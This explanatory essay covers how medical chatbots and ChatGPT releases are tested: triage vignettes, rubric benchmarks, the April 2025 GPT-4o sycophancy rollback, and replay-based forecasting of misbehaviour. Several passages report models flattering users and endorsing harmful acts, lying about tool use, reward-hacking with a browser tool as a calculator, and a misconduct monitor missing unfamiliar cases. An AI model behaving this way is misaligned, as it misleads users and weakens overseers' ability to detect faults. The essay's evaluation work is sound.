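The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two forms, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as blood test results. For each of these 60 vignettes (short descriptions of a patient), the chatbot had to choose one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the right answers using published guidelines. Half the vignettes had one right answer, and for the other half either of two neighbouring letters was acceptable.

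Four details then varied. The patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman. Some versions mentioned an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of transport. Some added an opinion from a friend or relative, for example "My friend said it's nothing serious". With two options for each detail, each of the 60 vignettes had 16 versions, for a total of 960 test cases.

This is a factorial design. Suppose testers compared patients who mention a friend's opinion with other patients who don't. If the first group happened to include more people with asthma, the testers couldn't tell whether the friend or the asthma had changed the advice. In a factorial design, every vignette appears in every combination. Eight of its 16 versions include the opinion, and each of those has a twin that is otherwise identical. If $y$ is 1 when the chatbot's advice isn't urgent enough and 0 otherwise, the effect of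 the opinion on that vignette is

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\left(y_j^{\text{with}} - y_j^{\text{without}}\right)$$

The researchers can measure the effects of race, sex and obstacles by pairing the same 16 answers differently. Changing one factor at a time from a common starting point would have required 40 answers for the same precision, eight for the starting point and eight for each of the four changes. It also wouldn't have shown whether a friend's opinion matters more when the patient is a woman.

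Only the friend's or relative's opinion had a significant effect, and only in vignettes with two acceptable answers. The chatbot's recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers with the opinion and 3.3% without it. The researchers report an odds ratio of 11.7 from a statistical model that compares versions of the same vignette, while the raw counts give about 4.5. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. All but two of the 32 shifts that followed an opinion stayed within the acceptable range.

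Among patients who needed a doctor within two days or an emergency department, the chatbot's advice wasn't urgent enough in 17.0% of answers to Black patients and 14.3% of answers to white patients. The data fit a true difference anywhere from 8 points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them. The prompts also stated race only for Black patients, so the test compared stating a patient's race with leaving it out.

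### Two illnesses behind one failure rate

Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means advising more urgent care than the patient needs. The table covers the 30 vignettes with one right answer.

| Right answer | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
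| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

The over-triage came mostly from patients without test results. The chatbot always told a patient with a sore throat to stay at home when he reported a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, but it sent him to a doctor in 13 of 16 versions when he gave only his symptoms. Across all the harmless cases, the over-triage rate was 34% with test results and 95% without them, though the chatbot sent none of these patients to an emergency department. Most people who ask a chatbot about a sore throat have no blood test to report, so the 95% figure is closer to their experience.

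Journalists and critics paid most attention to the missed emergencies. The 51.6% figure represents 33 of 64 answers, which covered only two illnesses. One patient had an asthma attack that his inhaler wasn't controlling, and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows that the chatbot under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 answers. It under-triaged the diabetic patient in five of 16 answers when he gave his laboratory results and in none when he gave only symptoms. When given the results, the chatbot sometimes recognised the condition but called it mild and recommended a doctor's appointment.

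If the 64 answers were independent, the margin of error would be ±12 points. Miller's formula for grouped cases, applied to the four vignettes, gives about ±37 points, which is itself a rough estimate because there are so few groups. An anonymous referee made a similar objection in the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature Medicine*, writing that the researchers haven't really tested the model 960 times if the variations hardly change the outcome.

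The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. The chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Pooling both sets would reduce under-triage to 17%, but that figure would depend just as much on which illnesses the researchers picked. Comparing the sets is more informative, because it shows that the chatbot recognised emergencies with unmistakable symptoms but missed those in which a patient who still seemed fairly well was getting worse.

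The test also checked whether the chatbot displayed a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. In one scenario, a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although normal blood tests don't make him any safer. Seven such scenarios, each written with and without findings, made 14 vignettes, and the banner appeared at least once for only four of them. Its disappearance when normal results were added is an invariance failure like those of the sentiment classifiers. This is stronger evidence than the 51.6% because people can recognize the error without agreeing on a triage level.

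The chatbot also had to state its confidence, but this did not help identify mistakes. Its confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers compared answers within the same vignette. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reported a similar result for other chatbots on mental health cases. They rated their confidence high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

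### Did the answer format cause the errors?

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower objected to the method, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. It also said that only a limited number of people had access, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues refer to millions of users.

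The prompt ruled out an ordinary conversation. The chatbot had to use only the information in the message, explain its view in at most 150 words, choose exactly one letter and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested how much these rules matter. They first wrote 17 scenarios of their own with the help of language models. Five models gave the right advice in 63.6% of cases under the Mount Sinai rules and in 70.1% when a patient wrote naturally and the model could answer freely. For one asthma patient, the researchers changed only the answer format. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the emergency department in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it answered in free text. GPT-5.2 went from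 four to 25, and Gemini 3 Flash from six to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

An early version of the paper attributed the failures to the format rather than the models' ability. When the researchers repeated the test on the 60 original vignettes with six models, the result reversed. They used a small factorial design that crossed two wordings with two answer formats. A physician checked that the vignettes rewritten in a patient's voice kept the same facts and urgency.

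| Wording | Answer | Acceptable advice, 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

With either wording, the models missed fewer than half as many emergencies when they had to choose a letter, so the forced choice can't explain the Mount Sinai result in the way the early version suggested. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this and changed their title and conclusions.

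Part of the remaining difference comes from converting free-text answers to letters on the triage scale. A typical free-text answer told the diabetic patient to check his glucose and ketones immediately, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The scale has no letter for "today". Two language models graded the answers by their main recommendation, and every answer they marked as under-triage got a C, the letter just below emergency care. About 60% of all free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient didn't yet know. In a real conversation the patient could find out and report back, but this test ended after one reply.

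The right answers are also open to dispute. The three Mount Sinai physicians agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90, but all three co-wrote the study and worked from guidelines that one of them had collected. The physician who checked the graders for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department. Across 15 contested answers, this physician's choice fell within the acceptable range only six times. If the right answer for the asthma patient were C, 28 of the 33 missed emergencies would no longer count as missed.

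The low rate of 16.7% doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health either. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't get access to the product, which ran on a small version of GPT-5 at the time, so they tested other models. They also used only one of the 16 versions of each vignette. On those same versions, ChatGPT Health had missed one emergency out of four, and its advice was acceptable in 80.0% of the 60 vignettes, close to the other models' 81.8%.

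Referees had already raised the objection about format before publication, and Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had deliberately chosen fixed letters for the answers so that others could repeat the test and nobody would have to interpret the responses. They added a sentence admitting that open conversation might produce more hedged advice. They also argued that their vignettes were complete and well organised, so a chatbot that failed on them would be unlikely to do better with a real patient's vague account. That is plausible for a single message, but a real patient can answer questions, and the test gave the chatbot no chance to ask any.

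### What happened when people used the models

Researchers at Oxford ran a randomised trial to test whether conversation with a chatbot helps people with medical questions (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). They gave 1,298 participants written medical scenarios, drawn from a set of ten, and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do. They randomly assigned each participant to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups shouldn't come from one group knowing more medicine.

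The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, so a model's knowledge can be compared with what a person gets from using it.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants who used a model did no better than the control group on either task. On the conditions task, they scored about 60 points lower than the model did when it was given the whole scenario.

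The researchers read 30 of the conversations. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information back (Nature Asia, 2026). In other conversations, a model named a relevant condition, but the participant left it out of the final answer.

The overall result can be poor even if no single step goes very badly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that participants mention the decisive symptoms in 70% of conversations, the model names the right condition in 90% of those, and participants then include it in their answer 55% of the time. The combined success rate is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.55, or about 35%. More accurate diagnosis by the model might not help much. If it named the right condition every time participants mentioned the decisive symptoms, the rate would rise only to 38.5%. A question from the model about where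 the pain is, or one clear instruction at the end, could improve the other two steps.

Medical exam questions didn't predict these failures. An exam question contains all the relevant facts and usually nothing else, so it tests only the middle step. The Mount Sinai researchers cite a similar gap in their reply to the referees, with scores of 84–90% on tests of medical knowledge and 45–69% on tests of medical practice.

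Simulated patients were also a poor guide to how real users would do. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the participants, the models did much better than the people had. Like the airline's simulated customers, a simulated patient is cooperative and articulate, and it can draw on medical knowledge that most patients lack. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose that a tester instead answer the chatbot's questions, such as one about fever, with lines written in advance. The chatbot could then ask its questions without another model making up the answers, although the scripted answers might still be clearer than a real patient's.

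One limit of the trial is that its participants weren't ill. Someone acting out a headache from a written description can't notice that light hurts her eyes unless the description says so, and she has less reason than a frightened patient to read the reply carefully. Another limit is that all three models were old by 2026. Newer ones may ask better questions, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that they do.

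### Grading answers with physicians' criteria

In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, the model writes the next reply in a conversation about health instead of picking a multiple-choice answer. A grader checks the reply against a rubric that physicians have written for that conversation. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for something the reply should not contain (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). The score is the model's total as a share of the positive points available.

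An invented rubric for the asthma patient might look like this.

| Criterion | Points | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to go to an emergency department now | +10 | yes | no |
| Explains how to use the inhaler in the meantime | +6 | yes | yes |
| Asks about earlier stays in hospital | +4 | no | yes |
| Says he is safe because he can speak in full sentences | −8 | no | no |
| Score | out of 20 | 16 (80%) | 10 (50%) |

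The second reply could lead to the patient's death, yet it still earns half marks. An average over thousands of conversations can hide many such replies, so a buyer should also check how often a model misses the most important criterion.

HealthBench's 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to a comparison in *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark in Chinese. Most of the conversations are invented, based on situations the physicians listed. A survey, *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), reports that the best models' average scores doubled within a year but that their worst-case performance was a third lower, with emergencies among the weak points. Worst-case performance is a model's lowest score when it answers the same conversation several times, a measure similar in purpose to pass^k for customer-service agents. Emergency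 referral was one of HealthBench's themes, and OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside the benchmark, so the company had a way to look for missed emergencies before Mount Sinai did.

Later benchmarks score replies differently. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases in which clinicians ask the questions, and it adjusts scores for length because a model could otherwise meet more criteria simply by writing more. *ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria for every case and gives no credit to a reply that meets too few of them. This penalises thin answers, but a reply can meet enough criteria to get credit and still fail to mention the ambulance. PhysicianBench, whose 100 cases involve work in patients' electronic records, is stricter. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses the benchmark, counts a case as successful only if the agent passes every checkpoint. There are 670 checkpoints in total, so an agent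 that passed each one 95% of the time would complete only about 71% of the cases, if its mistakes were independent.

*GAPS* (2025) criticizes the rubrics themselves. Physicians assign points to each criterion without having to give a reason, so standards may differ between conversations, and the points aren't tied to the strength of the medical evidence. *GAPS* instead generates its criteria from published guidelines. This makes the criteria more consistent, but it helps less when physicians disagree about how a guideline applies to a patient, as they did in the asthma case.

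HealthBench uses the language model GPT-4.1 as its grader, and its makers compared that grader with physicians. *ClinConsensus* uses two models as graders. Agreement between two graders depends heavily on the answers they read. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' first experiment, two models assigned the same triage letter to 94.7% of free-text answers, a kappa of 0.92. In the second, they agreed on 88.5%. When the researchers picked 24 answers that included many difficult ones, the two models agreed on only 13.

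The researchers later asked the physician what the chatbot had literally recommended in 15 of the difficult answers. The physician agreed with at least one of the graders in all 15 cases. The graders had mostly read the advice correctly, and the dispute was about what the patient should have done. The refund shop's correction for a grader's error rate can't solve this problem because it assumes the human labels are right.

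### From a good answer to a healthier patient

The Mount Sinai test and HealthBench support claims about a model's answers. They can show that a chatbot misses a kind of emergency or that a new version has become worse at spotting it, and they are easy enough to repeat after every update. The Oxford trial supports claims about a person and a model working together on a written case. A developer who claims that a chatbot helps people make better decisions needs a trial of this kind, with a control group, because users who decide well with the chatbot might have decided just as well after an ordinary web search.

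Supporting a claim about health requires a record of what happened to real patients, which data from real users don't always include. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 completed sessions by real users of Symptomate, a public website where people enter their symptoms and learn how urgently they need care. The site recorded what users said they intended to do next, so the data don't show whether they saw a doctor or recovered. Users also chose between a questionnaire and a chatbot, so a difference between the two groups could come from the kinds of people who chose each one.

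A trial of outcomes would have to be much larger than the Oxford one because serious harm is rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two groups, with $p$ the average rate of harm, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

people. If 1% of users would otherwise come to serious harm and a good chatbot reduced this to 0.8%, each group would need about 36,000. Symptomate had enough visitors for that in 28 weeks. To run such a trial, it would have to assign the questionnaire or the chatbot at random and find out weeks later who had ended up in hospital.

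## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: good test results and a withdrawal

A trial of health outcomes takes months, but OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Before an update, the company gives the new version to a small number of ChatGPT users and watches how they react. In April 2025 an update did well on this test and the others, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

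According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that ChatGPT told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

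Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user too much.

### Four checks before the release

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which are fixed batches of test cases with no live users. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, so a model that solved an equation correctly and then flattered the user would still get full marks for the equation.

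Experienced staff also talked with the new version, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to validate the user. Three employees told them the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. If the newspaper's account is right, the company overruled a specific warning about sycophancy rather than a general sense that something was off.

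The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users who wanted help causing direct harm. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. It measured invented facts and deception too, but mainly to track progress over time. A user who wants encouragement to send her sister a furious letter isn't malicious, and a reply that encourages her breaks no rule about weapons or fraud.

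The last check was an A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the product. Users liked the new version, and four employees told the newspaper that users were also more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI gave these results more weight than some testers' unfavorable impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

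### Users' approval in training and in testing

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes meant to improve the use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of the user made the sycophancy worse.

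A simplified reward with two signals shows how a modest change can have this effect:

$$R = (1-w)M + wT$$

Suppose an answer's total score is $(1-w)M + wT$, where $M$ is its score on the main signal, $T$ is its score from users' ratings and $w$ is the weight on those ratings. A user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.2, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. With a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, so training favours flattery even though nobody at the company asked for it.

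The A/B test couldn't correct this because it also measured approval. If training has raised users' ratings by teaching the model to flatter them, a test based on ratings will show an improvement. Testing with more users would have measured their approval of the flattery more precisely, but it wouldn't have fixed the problem.

Experiments have since confirmed that people like sycophantic answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who got a sycophantic model ended up about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. Yet they rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Nobody knows who was at fault in those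 conflicts, but in two further experiments 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where an online community had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong, and the effects were larger.

OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A longer A/B test would help only if it measured something other than how many users return each day, since flattery also brings users back.

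Small A/B tests can also miss rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. By the sample-size formula used for the medical trial, a test would need about 112,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.20%. Flattery in April was far more common, so OpenAI could have had someone score a few hundred randomly chosen answers from each group in the A/B test for sycophancy.

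### Turning an impression into a test

The testers could also have turned their unease into a batch test within a day or two. They could have written 100 messages from people with poor plans or angry grievances, had the old and new versions answer each one, and asked readers who didn't know which version was which to pick the more flattering answer. If the versions were equally flattering, the readers would choose the new one between about 40 and 60 times. A result of 70 would have given the testers numerical evidence that the new version was more flattering, which they could have weighed against the A/B test.

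OpenAI restored a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Comparing a new version with the previous one shows only what has become worse, so it can miss a problem that both versions share. The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but these can't simply be attributed to the April update, which was in use for less than a week.

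### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was testers' judgement or A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its offline and A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

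The sycophancy test appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model it released that August. The test uses fixed messages that resemble real traffic and could provoke a bad answer. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better, and GPT-5's standard version scored 0.052, a fall of 64%. OpenAI also checked a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, which it could have done in April. Sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

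The two methods agree fairly well, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same scorer produced the test results, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery the scorer detects. Users' ratings had caused a similar problem in April.

In October the company added tests for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations in which the user shows signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. It also ran them on the August model, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The table shows the share of acceptable answers reported in the next document, *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), which covers all three versions of the default model.

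| Version | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, 15 August | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November | 88.3% | 94.5% |

Like the forbidden-refund batch, these tests consist of deliberately hard cases. The tests were also still changing. In October the August model had scored 50.7% on emotional reliance, 18 points below its score in the table.

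GPT-5.1 failed about twice as often as the version it replaced on the mental health cases (11.7%, up from 5.6%) and about four times as often on emotional reliance (5.5%, up from 1.4%). OpenAI called both regressions slight and released the model. OpenAI's A/B tests, which by then measured undesired answers directly, suggested a small improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, both with low confidence. The decision may have been reasonable, since the cases were close to the worst imaginable and the model still did better than the August version. But a promise to consider such problems as reasons to block a release has little force without a limit set in advance, like the refund shop's release rule.

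OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that simulated users now react to the model's replies over a long conversation, and that the grader judges every reply instead of only the last one. GPT-5.5 Instant did about as well as its predecessor. The card has no separate figure for sycophancy, so outsiders can't use it to check whether flattery has returned. Before releasing the related GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

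### Measurements from outside

Before their experiments on people, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. They gave the models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts such as forging a signature. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers had checked its grading against human raters.

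On average, the models endorsed the writer's action in 51% of the forum posts and 47% of the harmful statements. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48% higher. The paper's headline claim that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans seems to be the average of these three figures. That would make it a gap in percentage points, since the human rate on the forum posts was zero by design. The rates also exclude answers that neither clearly endorsed nor rejected the action. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice counted.

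The researchers tested the models, but most people use finished products. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through both the programming interfaces that developers use and the public websites, collecting 57,000 answers. The answers from the websites were generally more sycophantic, possibly because companies add instructions there that make the chatbot warmer.

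One of their tests needs no answer key. The model reads two accounts of the same quarrel, one from each person involved, and says after each whether the writer is at fault. If it says neither writer is at fault, it has sided with whoever was asking. DeepSeek did this in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface but in 43% on its website, contrary to the general trend.

Results also depend on what a test counts as sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) explains that SycEval tests whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. ELEPHANT, the benchmark that Klem and Peters adapted, tests whether a model's answers protect the user's self-image. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT. The user's wording also affects results. In *SyPS* (2026), the same situation could get a different verdict when the user sought validation or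 applied emotional pressure, both of which tended to make models more sycophantic.

### A missing test, or a limit of all such suites?

OpenAI could have had a sycophancy test in April 2025. Its staff had discussed the risk, and its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test in 2022. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces published measurements of sycophancy back to work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeat the answer a user prefers. After OpenAI added its own test and trained against sycophancy, the measured rate fell by about two thirds. This suggests that the missing test was an ordinary omission that the company could simply correct.

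But the older tests mostly measured agreement with opinions and factual claims, whereas the April version endorsed people's anger and impulsive plans. A model can rank first on one sycophancy test and last on another, so OpenAI might have added one of the older tests and still seen a good score.

The August model is stronger evidence of a general limit. It was much less sycophantic, yet it did badly on hard cases of delusion and emotional reliance that OpenAI had not yet put into a test. Each time, OpenAI expanded its test suite after users had already encountered the problem. The lack of a sycophancy test explains why that fault got through in April, but adding one did little to protect users from the next fault. Replaying real conversations with a new model can reveal faults that nobody has listed, but someone still needs the authority to delay a release over a fault that no test measures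 yet.

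## ChatGPT releases: replaying real conversations with the new model

OpenAI's test batches missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update because nobody had written a test for it. In June 2026 the company introduced a method that needs no written test cases. Testers take recent conversations between users and the current model, delete the model's last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. If the conversations are a fair sample of what users ask, the share of bad replies forecasts how often the new model will misbehave after release.

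OpenAI calls this Deployment Simulation. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) introduces it for a general audience, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the full study.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a user asks GPT-5.2 to explain her lease, then asks how much the deposit is in dollars at today's exchange rate. GPT-5.2 answers, and the conversation continues. Some weeks later, OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave.

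The testers draw user messages at random from recent conversations. If they draw the question about the deposit, they keep the conversation up to that question and delete the rest. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the testers' list, and the testers add any it finds. A grader then checks every reply for each behaviour on the list. If GPT-5.4 claimed to have looked up the exchange rate when it hadn't, the grader would record a lie about tools. The share of replies with each behaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once GPT-5.4 is released, the testers run the same graders on real conversations with it to check the forecast against the actual rates.

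Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly kinds of deception, such as presenting made-up facts as true. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons in writing before it answers. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 Thinking and 200,000 with each of the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

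### How close the forecasts came

The researchers measure error as a factor. For a forecast $f$ and a real rate $r$, it is

$$\max\left(\frac{f}{r}, \frac{r}{f}\right)$$

According to OpenAI, the median error across the releases was a factor of 1.5. For example, if the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast of 15 or 6.67 is wrong by that factor. The largest errors were roughly ten times larger than the median. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

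| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the method's best result because it predicted a threefold rise in lies about tools. The last row is its worst, because the forecast for calculator hacking was far below the old rate, but the behavior became three times as common.

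Some of the smaller errors are probably due to chance. In 200,000 replies, a behaviour with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would appear twice on average, but it could easily appear four times or not at all.

For a release decision, it may be enough to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's challenging prompts, a test set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Across three releases and nine kinds of disallowed content, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases. Replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). In the 14 cases with smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance, with replay correct in eight and the challenging prompts in nine.

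Replay did better than the challenging prompts on the large changes because of five cases that it predicted correctly and they didn't. Three of the five concern extremism, where no model failed any of the challenging prompts, so those prompts couldn't have predicted a change in either direction. This is a weakness of a fixed test set, but a developer could also fix it by writing harder prompts.

### Do the forecasts beat guessing?

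A developer could also use the old model's real rate as the forecast for the new model. For GPT-5.4, replay did better than this guess on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score over all 20 was no better. Replay did better on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours replay, because the guess is bound to be wrong about behaviours that change a lot, and nobody knows before the release which ones will.

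The researchers registered their forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rules in a public registry on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April. According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

The March forecasts weren't significantly better than either the old rates or the challenging prompts. The April forecasts clearly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006). The researchers then found two mistakes in their baselines, both of which had favoured replay. In one, someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With both corrected, the advantage over the challenging prompts was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers say this result shouldn't count as confirmation. The challenging prompts were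 also at a disadvantage, because the researchers had to convert the prompts' scores into real-world rates using a line fitted to only three earlier models.

Grading errors could make the forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. It would report 10 cases per 100,000 for a model that never misbehaved, close to GPT-5.4's observed rate for helping with non-violent crime (11.4). It would make the same mistakes after the release, so the forecast would match the outcome even though both were wrong. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety documents, but a match between forecast and outcome is not evidence that either rate is right.

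### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI considers this a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. An ordinary arithmetic test probably wouldn't expose this behavior, because the answer may well be correct.

Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have found calculator hacking before release. The old conversations only had to include the kind of question that prompts GPT-5.1 to do it, not examples of the behaviour itself. OpenAI knows of no other significant new misbehaviour in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. But the researchers ran the audit after they knew about calculator hacking, which was relatively common, so the result is weak evidence about whether an audit would find something rarer.

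An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new misbehaviour. By the researchers' calculation, this rules out new misbehaviour in more than about one in 35,000 replies. At that rate, 700,000 replies would contain about 20 cases, and almost certainly at least ten. The calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times, but one success isn't enough evidence for that.

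A test of a related system suggests that new kinds of misconduct are harder to find. OpenAI uses a monitor that rates misconduct by its coding agents from 0 to 4, and human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4. To imitate unfamiliar misconduct, the company removed the descriptions of known kinds from the monitor's instructions, one at a time. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3 or higher. Most of these cases would therefore have received a suspicious rating without reaching a reviewer.

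### Separating two sources of error

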